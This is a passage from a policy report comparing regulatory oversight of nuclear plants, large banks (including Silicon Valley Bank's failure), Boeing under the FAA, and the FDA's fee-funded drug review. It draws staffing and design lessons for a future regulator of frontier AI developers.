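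The NRC staff's own list of drawbacks includes some of the most specific objections. Without large teams examining a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden faults and be slower to notice the early causes of declining performance. One of the four regional offices formally declined to agree to the paper. The recorded dissent, which the NRC has not published, concerned a separate change to which problems inspectors document.

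That change will make the cuts harder to evaluate. Inspectors used to record some problems that might have affected safety later, but now a problem generally must have had an actual effect to count as a green finding. Companies must still fix problems that don't qualify, but the number of published findings will probably fall whether or not plants improve. The staff plan to review the new programme by December 2028. By then they will have only about two years of data on precursors, which are so rare that a moderate rise could look like chance. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, asked what results would lead the NRC to restore requirements it had dropped.

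### An agency losing its experts

The NRC made these cuts while losing staff. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), a commentary that supports the NRC's reforms, summarises a September 2026 report on the losses by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Between July 2024 and June 2026 the workforce fell 16%, from 2,957 to 2,477. About 740 people left and 270 joined. Nearly everyone who left retired or resigned, and a federal hiring freeze kept the agency from replacing many of them. Even during the freeze, the agency protected its presence at the plants. In June 2025 NRC officials said they had advertised only three vacancies so far, including one for a senior resident inspector.

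GAO did not conclude that safety had suffered. Most of the NRC officials and outside stakeholders it interviewed were not concerned about the agency's ability to ensure safety or review applications on time. Their answers are opinions rather than measurements, and half of the stakeholders had hired former NRC employees. NRC officials said that more efficient procedures could reduce the agency's staffing needs by about 300 full-time posts. GAO thought it was too soon to tell whether such changes had made up for the staff losses.

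Commissioner Bradley Crowell was less confident. He told senators in May that the agency had lost 510 people in 16 months and hired 59, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. He said the most experienced staff had left and that interns and fellows would replace them. Headcount does not measure this loss of experience, which matters particularly for inspectors because they need to recognise when a plausible explanation is wrong.

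Still, a bigger staff does not always work faster. The NRC grew to about 4,000 people by 2010 because it expected a wave of new reactors, yet it took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. In 2026, with far fewer people, it approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months. In EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, Crowell attributes some of this speed to the small number of applications, which lets reviewers mostly handle one at a time. He expects trouble when several designs arrive together. His concern is with bM, the part of the workload formula that grows with the number of designs under review.

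Former NRC staff are in demand because investors have put billions of dollars into nuclear start-ups. Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, says these companies pay people "far more than the federal government pays". Congress gave the NRC new powers over hiring and pay in the ADVANCE Act, but the agency has used them only for 18 bonuses totaling $335,000. Officials told GAO that they could hardly justify raises for a few people without raising pay for whole categories of staff, which would probably increase the fees that applicants pay.

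GAO's *Nuclear Power: Actions Needed to Improve NRC's Assessment of Its Workforce Needs* recommends that the NRC finish a workforce planning tool that has already missed two target dates. Freedom Bunker complains that GAO never multiplied the expected applications by the hours each would take to work out how many reviewers the NRC needs. After half a century of regulating reactors, the NRC is still working out how to estimate the staff it needs. Staffing estimates for a regulator of frontier AI developers call for caution, because that regulator would start with no such history.

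### Thousands of users of radioactive materials

Hospitals use radioactive materials to treat cancer, and industrial radiographers use them to look for cracks in welds. In much of the country, states license and inspect these users in place of the NRC, under agreements they have signed with it. These Agreement States license most materials users. In 2026 the NRC budgeted about $25 million to oversee and support them, slightly more than the baseline inspections of all the nuclear power plants would cost at its hourly rate.

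Under the NRC's long-standing schedule, inspectors visit the most hazardous users about once a year and the least hazardous about once every five years. The NRC charges a radiographer it licenses $34,300 a year and many smaller users $16,700. Even if the whole fee went on inspections, it would pay for about 100 hours of staff time for the radiographer and 50 for a smaller user, compared with the 1,245 hours provided by the revised programme for a power plant.

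The difference fits the view that officials watch firms closely when there are few of them and only occasionally when there are thousands. But reactors are far more dangerous than most hospital equipment, so a regulator might reasonably watch reactors more closely even if the two groups were equal in number. We cannot tell from the NRC's practice how much of the difference is due to numbers and how much to danger.

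Light oversight has also left the security of radioactive sources an unsolved problem. Thieves could use some of these sources to make a dirty bomb, an explosive that scatters radioactive material. Close attention to the 54 power plants does not help, because the sources are kept elsewhere. In mid-2026, GAO (2026) named the security of such sources as one of three areas in which the NRC most needed to act. The NRC had carried out none of the nine recommendations that GAO had given priority a year earlier.

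### Where the comparison with AI holds

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, and their worst accidents could harm people far away. Two permanent inspectors would cost about $1 million a year at the NRC's rates, which a company earning billions could easily pay. Finding people who understand the company and persuading them to stay would be harder.

The comparison is weaker for what inspectors would look at. A reactor stays where it was built, and a resident inspector can walk up to a pump and see whether it works. A developer may have its offices in one city, its computers in several others and its customers everywhere. An inspector at headquarters would see little by walking around, and would work more like the teams that supervise large banks. Nobody can copy a reactor the way users copied LLaMA's weights. Users of radioactive materials may therefore be a better comparison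 for fine-tuners and deployers, although a hospital needs a licence for its radioactive source and cannot copy it.

Nuclear plants also change slowly. American reactors are about 42 years old on average, and according to the NRC staff, their owners now mostly preserve the original designs. An inspector's knowledge of a plant stays useful for years, so a thorough engineering inspection every four years made some sense. A frontier developer may replace every model it offers, and many of its safeguards, in that time. Inspectors would still benefit from knowing the company's managers and habits, but they would have to relearn much of the technology.

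The largest difference is that the NRC can measure risk better than an AI regulator could. Its engineers estimate how likely various failures are to damage a reactor's core, and inspectors concentrate on the ones that matter most. When the staff cut the programme, they reduced fire inspections only slightly, because fires inside plants were a significant source of risk in these estimates. The staff also had 25 years of records of precursor events, classified by fairly stable criteria. AI developers have no comparable record. An AI regulator that wanted to reduce its inspections by 38% would have little evidence for deciding which ones to drop, or for telling later whether it had dropped too many.

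Even the NRC may not always station inspectors at every plant. Its promise of two resident inspectors covers today's large reactors, and its staff have not yet decided whether the next generation needs any. If companies build many of the small reactors they are planning, the NRC will have to choose between hiring many more inspectors and watching each site less closely.

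## Large banks: teams assigned to one firm

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, assigns a team of officials to each of the largest American banking companies. These officials read the company's internal reports, question its managers and judge whether those managers understand the risks they are taking.

### A team's working year

Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues (2015), in *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions*, describe this work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where all six worked. In 2014 the New York Fed supervised 12 of the 16 companies that the Fed considered most important to the stability of the financial system. Nine of the 12 were banks. Each company had its own team, averaging 12 people and ranging from 8 to 21, according to revised figures that Eisenbach and colleagues published in 2017. About nine specialists in particular risks, such as bad loans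 or a shortage of cash, also worked on each company, bringing the total to roughly 20 officials per company.

A senior officer leads the team and deals with the company's chief executive and board. Other members follow the company's finances, main businesses or internal management, and meet the executives in charge. They may ask for any report the company produces, and they receive some daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly. There are too many reports to study in full, so they mostly look for changes. Reports written for the board are especially useful because they show what the directors knew when they made a decision. Team members also put the same question to several managers, since conflicting answers can reveal a problem.

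If something looks wrong, the team investigates by requesting special data or testing individual transactions. It can also open a formal examination, with a written scope, a meeting to present the results and a final report. Teams often prefer informal investigations because they can start them sooner. Each year the senior officer drafts a plan based on the company's main risks, leaving some time for surprises. A committee of senior Fed officials sets the final priorities, and the company never sees the plan. About half of the teams' work involves comparing several companies.

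When a team identifies a weakness, it usually tells the company in a written finding to fix the problem, either immediately or within a reasonable time. From January 2011 to November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,500 findings to its 12 companies, or about 30 a year to each. Nearly half were still open at the end of that period, after 1.7 years on average. Over the same four years, the New York Fed took only about 20 formal actions, such as orders and fines, which have legal force.

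The argument for overseeing AI developers closely gave no number of staff per firm, and these figures help to supply one. At 20 officials each, five developers would need 100 people and thirty would need 600, close to the 675 in the New York Fed's whole supervision group in 2014. An AI developer might need fewer than 20, since a large bank usually has more employees and more kinds of business. It might also need more, since its supervisors would lack the century of practice and settled ways of measuring a firm's strength that bank supervisors have. Team sizes also leave out much of the supporting work. Only about 240 of the 675 worked directly on the 12 largest companies. The others covered smaller and foreign banks, studied risks across the industry, trained as examiners or ran the office.

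### Capture by money and by familiarity

For years the New York Fed's teams did about 90% of their work in offices at the companies they supervised. By 2014 the share had fallen to 55%, and the New York Fed was moving the teams out permanently. Remote access to the companies' computer systems had become easy, and managers wanted their staff to share information with one another and stay independent. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, planned a similar move for its examiners. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that Comptroller Joseph Otting dropped the plan in late 2017 because he thought it impractical.

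Both agencies were worried about capture. An official who hopes for a better-paid job at a bank may go easy on it, and one who has spent years among bankers may come to see things as they do, even without wanting a job there. Dedicated teams are particularly exposed to both risks because they have wide discretion and work mostly in confidence, so outsiders rarely have the chance to notice leniency.

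Regulators usually rotate examiners to keep them from becoming too familiar with a bank. The Fed moves team members to another company after at most five years, and the OCC does the same with the lead examiners of large banks. But with rotation, teams also lose people who know the firm. From 2000 to 2014, the New York Fed's senior officers stayed with any one of the largest companies for an average of only 2.3 years, well short of the long acquaintance that dedicated teams are supposed to provide.

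To deal with the temptation of money, Wills recommends that supervisors wait several years before they may work for a firm they have supervised. This would make it harder to recruit AI specialists, who would have to accept a government salary and then wait years before joining some of the best-paying employers in the field.

Regulators can also examine one question across several firms at once. A team that has grown used to a bank's weak controls may notice the weakness when it sees how other banks handle the same problem. The Fed runs large reviews of this kind every year, and its review of banks' capital covered 31 companies in the mid-2010s. As a simpler check, the OCC has staff from outside the examination review the findings before the bank receives them.

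GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019) compared the OCC's policies with a framework for preventing regulatory capture and made nine recommendations. The OCC had no policy of checking data that might reveal conflicts of interest when it chose an examination team. GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019) explains that examiners also did not have to record important discussions with bankers, even though these could affect a decision to act against a bank. The findings show where banks could gain influence, but not how often they did.

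Some of these remedies work less well when there are few firms. With only three frontier developers, a supervisor who rotates every five years would run out of new companies after fifteen, and a comparison across firms would have only three cases. A cooling-off rule could bar a former official from most of the industry. Although having few developers makes close oversight cheaper, it may make it harder to keep supervisors independent.

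### Sorting banks by size

The OCC alone supervised more than 1,300 institutions in 2019, according to GAO's *Banks and Regulatory Capture* (2019). Assigning 20 officials to each would have taken more than 26,000 people. American regulators therefore watch small banks much less closely than large ones. The table shows the tiers the Federal Reserve used in 2023, with the best available staffing figures.

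| Tier | Firms | Staff per firm | How officials watch them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Globally important | Eight US banks | About 20 (New York, 2014) | Continuous monitoring, deep examinations, yearly reviews across firms |
| Large and foreign | US banks with $100 billion or more in assets; foreign banks of any size | 15 at Silicon Valley Bank in late 2022 | Continuous monitoring, examinations of one firm or several |
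| Regional | $10 billion to $100 billion | About 8 at Silicon Valley Bank before 2021 | Some monitoring, with separate examinations that depend on risk |
| Community | Under $10 billion | Examiners from a shared pool | One full examination, typically once a year |

The figure of 20 comes from a time when the top tier also included foreign banks and insurers. Staffing also varies a good deal within tiers. In 2014 the New York Fed had 32 officials for about 25 mid-sized foreign banks, and some of them covered several banks on their own.

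### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served mainly technology and life-science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as its customers deposited money they had raised from investors. Most of these deposits were uninsured, and SVB invested them largely in long-term securities, whose value falls when interest rates rise. Rates rose sharply in 2022, and customers began to withdraw money. On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the day after. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

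Supervisors at the San Francisco Fed had already found many of the weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its own review, published that April, counts 31 open findings at SVB, about three times as many as at similar banks. In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to raise cash when needed. In May 2022 they told SVB that its board, risk management and internal audit were inadequate. That November they told it that its models of interest-rate risk were unreliable. In December the team warned senior officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that SVB would suffer serious losses if it had to sell securities to pay them.

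They also misjudged some of the danger. They rated the bank's liquidity as strong in 2021, when one standard measure made its large, uninsured deposits look like a stable source of funding. They saw problems with interest-rate risk in their examinations from 2020 onwards, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022.

Several things slowed SVB's supervisors down. In autumn 2021 the team considered rating the bank's governance as deficient, but officials decided against it because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months earlier. The downgrade came in August 2022. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority over ratings, but in practice it sought agreement from staff at the Fed's Board in Washington, who also graded its work as a supervisor. After the downgrade, officials began drafting an agreement that would commit SVB to fixing its problems, and they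 were still working on it when the bank failed more than seven months later.

Fed staff also said they began to feel pressure after 2018 to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them, although no written policy required this. In 2021 they warned SVB to expect an enforcement agreement about its information technology, then dropped the matter because they thought policymakers would not support it.

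Regulatory capture does not seem to explain the delay. The Fed found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors, although SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the San Francisco Fed's board. ABA Banking Journal reports that senior Fed officials considered removing him as the bank's condition worsened, but feared that this would alert the market. Rotating supervisors would have added little, because the team was new in 2021. It saw problems that its predecessors had missed or excused, but hesitated to contradict them.

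The Fed was judging its own conduct, and it put part of the blame on policies adopted under an earlier vice chair. Testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023) instead compares bank examination to management consulting and argues that supervisors needed to focus on core financial risks more than they needed to be tougher. The list of open findings gives this some support, since 13 of the 31 concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, while six concerned liquidity and one concerned interest rates. But misplaced attention cannot explain why supervisors who had issued six findings on liquidity in November 2021 rated liquidity satisfactory the following August.

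Supervisors at SVB had recognised much of the danger but had not forced the bank to change. Similar cases preceded the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when supervisors found risks at large banks that later failed but did not always act on them, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2019). A shortage of staff can also do damage. Signature Bank in New York failed two days after SVB. Its supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, had been unable to staff a dedicated team properly, according to JD Supra's *FRB, FDIC and GAO Release Reports*, and lowered the bank's rating only the day before it failed. With more people, officials might have recognised the danger at Signature earlier.

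### Moving up a tier

The Fed's supervisory tiers delayed large-bank supervision of SVB. In 2018 the Fed raised the threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion in assets to $100 billion, which kept SVB in the regional tier for at least three more years. Scheduled supervision of the bank fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew quickly. As SVB approached $100 billion, supervisors held back because senior officials did not want them to apply large-bank standards early.

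When SVB moved up to large-bank supervision in February 2021, the Fed had no plan for the transition. The San Francisco Fed asked only then to expand the team from about 8 people to 20, and it had filled 15 of the posts by the end of 2022. The new team needed time to learn about the bank, and some stricter rules had long phase-in periods. SVB would have faced its first official stress test, a simulation of how a bank would fare in a severe downturn, in 2024. The Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) recommended that large-bank supervisors start working with a bank before it crosses the threshold, for example through joint reviews.

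Under the FRONTIER Act, developers could change tiers more abruptly. A developer that spent heavily before selling anything could jump from the bill's lowest tier to its highest once it earned more than $5 billion, perhaps within a year or two. If the regulator waited until then to assign staff, they would start learning about the company when millions of people were already using its models.

SVB also supports the objection to watching only a few firms. Its problems grew fastest while it was still in the regional tier, and it was never among the eight banks in the top tier, so supervising those eight more closely would not have helped.

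### Why AI developers resemble banks

Most of the evidence about an AI developer's risks, like a bank's, is in its documents, its computer systems and what its staff know, so a supervisor could examine much of it remotely. The Fed leaves banks to manage their own risks and checks whether they do it well. An AI regulator would probably have to work the same way, because it could not test every behaviour of every model itself.

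Banks can also change much faster than nuclear reactors. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size in about two years and lost a large part of its deposits in a day. In this respect, a frontier AI developer is more like Silicon Valley Bank than like a reactor.

Bank supervisors have some advantages that AI regulators would lack. They can measure a bank's capital and cash, although the figures are sometimes misleading, as they were at SVB. They also have established ways of closing a failed bank and paying its insured depositors. No comparable procedure exists for a model whose weights have leaked, so an AI supervisor would have to act sooner. The Fed spent more than seven months drafting an informal agreement with SVB, and in that time a frontier developer might release two or three new models.

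## Boeing: delegated certification in an industry of few manufacturers

Boeing is the only American manufacturer of large passenger jets, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has engineers and inspectors who work only on Boeing. Yet two of the company's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, and in January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight. This record suggests that having few firms to oversee is not enough to make oversight adequate.

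### How an aircraft gets its certificates

Salvador modelled his licensing scheme for AI on type certification, the procedure by which the FAA approves an aircraft design. After applying, the manufacturer agrees with the FAA on a certification basis, which lists the regulations the design must meet, any exemptions, and any special conditions for features the regulations do not cover. The manufacturer then writes certification plans, which state how it will show that the design meets each requirement. The two sides negotiate difficult points in documents called issue papers, all of which they must close before the FAA can approve the design.

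Next the manufacturer runs ground and flight tests and writes safety assessments, which estimate how likely and how serious each possible failure would be. FAA staff, or people acting for them, check the evidence and make a finding of compliance for each requirement. When the findings are complete, the FAA issues the type certificate.

Certifying the 737 MAX took almost five years, from June 2012 to March 2017. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by officials from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, explains that Boeing applied to amend the certificate the 737 had held since 1967 rather than apply for a new one. For an amendment, the FAA examines the changes and whatever they affect, while the rest of the aircraft can keep to older regulations. The officials thought this procedure was adequate for assessing separate changes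 but not their combined effect.

A type certificate covers only the design. To build the aircraft in quantity, a manufacturer also needs a production certificate, which requires a quality system that reproduces the approved design every time. Each finished aircraft then receives its own airworthiness certificate, confirming that it matches the design and is safe to fly. If a fault appears in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, an order to everyone who operates the model. The day after the 2024 accident, the agency used one to ground 171 aircraft until operators had inspected the same panel on each.

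### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

Boeing's own employees do much of this checking. American law lets the FAA delegate examinations, tests and inspections to qualified people outside the government, a practice older than the FAA. For decades officials mostly delegated this work to individual engineers at the manufacturers. Boeing now holds an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which a unit inside the company makes findings of compliance, approves design changes and issues airworthiness certificates. The unit's members represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. The FAA decides which findings to make itself.

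The main reason for delegation is expertise. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post in favour of delegation, puts the number of FAA certification engineers at roughly 400 and the number of Boeing engineers at 40,000 to 45,000. Even if these figures are quite inaccurate, the FAA could not check every calculation itself. Most aviation regulators delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not object to how much the FAA delegated to Boeing, provided that the FAA stayed closely enough involved.

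In 2019 Boeing's ODA had about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it had 45, or one official for every 33 delegates. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and some of those may have been new to the work. The office had two technical staff for each of Boeing's five aircraft programmes. They had to make the findings the FAA had retained and audit the ones it had delegated.

Forty-five officials for one company is a large team by the standards of bank supervision, where the New York Fed had about 20. But a regulator needs more people for a firm whose products take thousands of engineers to design. In the workload formula, the staff-years needed per firm (a) can be so high that the regulator can't handle even one firm. The FAA used delegation to reduce a.

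### What the FAA did not see in the 737 MAX

Both crashes involved MCAS, a software function that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing first designed it for sharp turns at high speed. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds but did not describe the change in the certification plans or in some of the safety assessments. MCAS was also missing from the final draft of the pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training did not know enough about it to judge what pilots needed to learn.

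The FAA learned about MCAS in pieces. Boeing described it across several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and discussed it with separate groups of officials. The FAA received only a summary of the analysis of what could go wrong, too late to influence the design.

The FAA also gave up some opportunities to examine the design more closely. It initially let the ODA accept about 40% of the project's certification plans, and later added more. It first kept the safety documents related to MCAS for itself, then delegated those too. In hindsight, the Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The team reasoned that Boeing was using the stabiliser in a way the regulations did not address, which should have prompted an issue paper. Work on that paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser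 could overpower the elevator, the control surface pilots use to raise the nose.

The team was more cautious about staffing. It wrote that shortages "may have contributed" to the FAA having too few specialists on the project. Some of the agency's engineers had little experience with key parts of the design, and it had very few experts on how pilots interact with aircraft systems. The lack of these experts affected the FAA's standards as well as its review. Boeing assumed that a pilot would react to an MCAS failure within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance for test flights. The team found no studies supporting that guidance, and research on airline pilots had found much slower reactions. Keeping such standards up to date is part of F, the regulator's fixed workload.

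Some people inside Boeing might have told the FAA more. The team found signs of undue pressure on the ODA's engineers. Boeing's procedures required these engineers to try to settle questions within the ODA first, and to submit a summary of any conversation they had with the FAA.

A larger staff following the same procedures might still have missed the danger. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established process. Even so, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

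### What the FAA knew before the door-plug accident

On 5 January 2024 an Alaska Airlines 737-9 lost a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. Eight people suffered minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA, found that workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug the previous September to reach rivets that needed repair. Somebody then closed it without its four securing bolts. The required record of the removal was never made, so no one inspected the work.

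This time the FAA already had much of the relevant information. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), Boeing's instruction for removing parts had figured in 16 compliance cases since 2018, nine reported by Boeing and seven raised by the FAA. Boeing had revised the instruction 11 times in ten years, and the FAA had accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions. Inspectors told investigators they knew of the problem's history.

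In the year to September 2023, inspectors completed 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, but none of them cited the instruction. The FAA then had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers overseeing Boeing's production, with five inspectors assigned to the 737.

The FAA's planning system gave the inspectors little help. A software tool scored each manufacturing site from 1 to 5 for risk, and the score determined how many audits the site received. Boeing's main plants build so many aircraft, with so many outside suppliers, that they would always fall in the highest category. Such a score can help the FAA divide inspectors among hundreds of sites, but it doesn't help five inspectors decide where to look in one factory. None of the inspectors interviewed knew how the tool selected areas for them to examine, and the NTSB could not establish whether the tool considered past violations.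 The FAA also typically kept enforcement records for only five years, half as long as the removal problem had lasted.

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said in the agency's *Boeing's Inadequate 'Training, Guidance and Oversight' Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025) that the failings "should have been evident to Boeing and to the FAA". The case counts seriously against the claim that officials oversee an industry better when it has few firms. These inspectors worked on Boeing, knew about the problem and repeatedly accepted fixes that did not work, although five people is a small team for an assembly line of that size.

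Delegation does not explain the accident, because the FAA had itself issued the airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX since November 2019. An FAA inspector presumably signed the certificate for this aircraft, but by then the cabin's interior panels would have covered the place where the bolts were missing, and the records did not show that anyone had removed them.

### Inspectors in the factories, and powers returned

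After the accident, the FAA stationed more inspectors at Renton and at the Kansas factory where Spirit AeroSystems builds the 737's fuselage. It also began hiring more than 15 other inspectors. Senior FAA officials met Boeing every week to review measures of factory quality, such as the hours of rework on each aircraft. The FAA also capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month (Michigan Public, 2025). By July 2026 it had raised the cap to 47, according to *FAA Says Boeing Can Decide Whether Or Not Its Planes Are Safe* (Werner, 2026).

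The FAA has returned Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates. It had withdrawn that power for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects. View from the Wing recounts that officials tried to restore it in August 2023. The door-plug accident ended that attempt. The inspector general found that officials had no objective criteria for restoring the power and had relied on just three inspections for the 787.

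The second attempt was more careful. From 29 September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors issued certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates, and it returned the whole task to Boeing on 20 July 2026.

Alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's work directly with its own, which most regulators can't do when they delegate. But Boeing knew which weeks were its own, and the FAA gave no defect counts in its announcement. The comparison also covered only the last step of production, where even an FAA inspector had presumably missed the bolts. The FAA justified returning the task by saying that its inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production, and the door-plug accident supports that argument.

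The inspector general's October 2024 audit of Boeing's production found weaknesses that limited the FAA's ability to identify and resolve problems, according to the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*. The FAA's own target dates for fixing these weaknesses run to March 2028. The inspector general has since opened another audit, on how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, as the German trade site airliners.de reported in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

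### Thousands of smaller companies

The FAA also oversees thousands of airlines, charter companies, tour operators and repair stations. The largest airlines have dedicated FAA offices. Smaller companies share the inspectors of a local district office, who use risk assessments to decide which companies to visit and what to check.

A regulator may know little about firms it seldom visits, such as helicopter tour operators. AVweb's *DOT Announces Audit of FAA Helicopter Tour Oversight* reports that tourist helicopters have had at least 58 crashes since 2008, 11 of them fatal. Some operators classify their sightseeing flights as aerial photography, which lets them follow the safety rules for private recreational pilots. The inspector general, who announced an audit in November 2026, said it was unclear how much the FAA knows about which operators do this.

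Inspectors can allocate visits by risk only if they know who is doing what. Placing more staff at Boeing would not help a regulator oversee tour operators, just as a team at a frontier developer would not learn which companies had altered its models.

### Did it help that there was only one manufacturer?

On one reading, concentration made the FAA dependent on Boeing. The company knew its aircraft far better than the officials did, chose how to present them, and employed most of the people who checked them. This dependence seems to have continued after the crashes. According to Senate Commerce Committee staff, Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

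But having more manufacturers would not have solved this problem. Each would still have known its own designs best, and the FAA would have had fewer people for each. More manufacturers would, however, have let officials compare Boeing's practices with those of other companies, such as how they record the parts their workers remove. Stopping one company's production would also have been less disruptive, although the FAA did ground the MAX for 20 months and cap its output.

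Others blame the law and the budget. House Transportation Committee Democrats (2021) called the certification process itself deeply flawed and pressed the FAA to carry out the 2020 Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which, among other things, gave the agency a say in whom Boeing appoints to its ODA. The inspector general's 2021 audit also found that the FAA was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to airfreight.news' *Watchdog calls FAA oversight still inadequate after reforms*. If money and law were the problem, having one manufacturer made it easier to solve, because the FAA could send its new inspectors to a few factories and cover every 737 MAX with a single production cap.

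This second reading fits the MAX better than the door plug. Rules on amended designs, a shortage of specialists and barriers between the ODA and the FAA all helped to hide MCAS, and Congress or the FAA could change each of them. But the door-plug accident happened almost five years after the second crash, after a new law had passed and after the DOT Office of Inspector General had warned in 2021 that it was not clear the FAA could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's ODA. Although the FAA had only one large manufacturer to fix, it made many of its biggest changes to factory oversight only after the door-plug accident.

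An AI regulator would probably depend on developers' employees in much the same way. The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would at least work outside the developer, but they would also need information from it. Some of the remedies proposed for Boeing would need few resources from an AI regulator. It could let a developer's safety staff speak to officials without going through their managers, and require the developer to report any change to a model that makes an earlier safety assessment out of date. Officials would still need enough technical knowledge to recognise which changes matter. The FAA had two technical staff for each Boeing programme and did not have enough of that knowledge.

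## Medicines and medical devices: fees that pay for overseeing thousands of firms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees thousands of companies that make medicines and medical devices, and charges them fees that cover much of the cost. It is the strongest counterexample to the view that a government cannot oversee hundreds of firms. But FDA officials mostly review products and see much less of the companies themselves, and for decades the agency has struggled to inspect all the factories it is responsible for.

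### How a drug wins approval

The FDA gained its power over new drugs in stages, often after a disaster. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poison used as antifreeze, after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. More than 100 people died. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, but gave the FDA only 60 days to reject the drug. According to *Certified Safe*, Congress extended the deadline to 180 days in 1962 and began requiring trials of whether drugs work, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States.

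A company first tests a new compound on animals. Before giving it to people, the company must register it with the FDA as an investigational new drug. Phase I trials look for toxic effects, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a huge file of trial results, manufacturing data and proposed labelling. FDA staff can refuse to accept an incomplete file. Once they accept a file, they check the evidence, inspect the factory if necessary, and either approve the drug or send a letter explaining why they have not. According to preliminary FDA figures for applications filed in fiscal year 2024, the agency approved 68% of standard applications and 76% of priority applications in the first round of review.

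Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation. The regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Because officials can refuse approval, they also influence how companies run the tests. The company pays for the experiments, which account for most of the expense. AI Now Institute's *What does the FDA do* adds that the manufacturer has to prove a drug is safe, so officials don't have to wait for harm and then prove the drug is dangerous.

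This division of labour helps explain how the FDA can oversee so many companies. Hundreds of doctors may work on a large trial, but the FDA only has to check the plan and the results. Most of its reviewing falls under bM, the part of the workload formula that grows with the number of products, and no team needs to spend years learning about each company. Companies also have a reason to behave well between applications, because they earn most from their newest drugs and even a very profitable firm will soon need another approval.

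### Fees in return for deadlines

By the early 1990s, companies were waiting more than two years for an FDA decision. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay fees and the FDA commits to review deadlines and staffing levels. The fees must add to the agency's taxpayer funding, not replace it. Congress has to renew the program every five years, and Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026) calls the renewal "must pass" legislation because the FDA depends on the money.

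The original law charged companies for each application, each factory and each product on the market. Since 2017, makers of brand-name drugs have paid only for applications and an annual "programme" fee for each approved product. Makers of generic drugs still pay for their factories. RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives the current charges:

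| Fee, fiscal year 2027 | Amount |
|---|---|
| New drug application with clinical data | $4,600,753 |
| New drug application without clinical data | $2,300,376 |
| Annual programme fee for a brand-name product | $416,857 |
| Generic drug application | $375,684 |
| Annual fee for a factory making finished generic drugs | $230,033 in the US, $245,033 abroad |
| Annual programme fee for a generic drug company | $192,729 to $1,927,291, depending on size |

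A small company can ask the FDA to waive the fee for its first application, and drugs for rare diseases are mostly exempt from application fees, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

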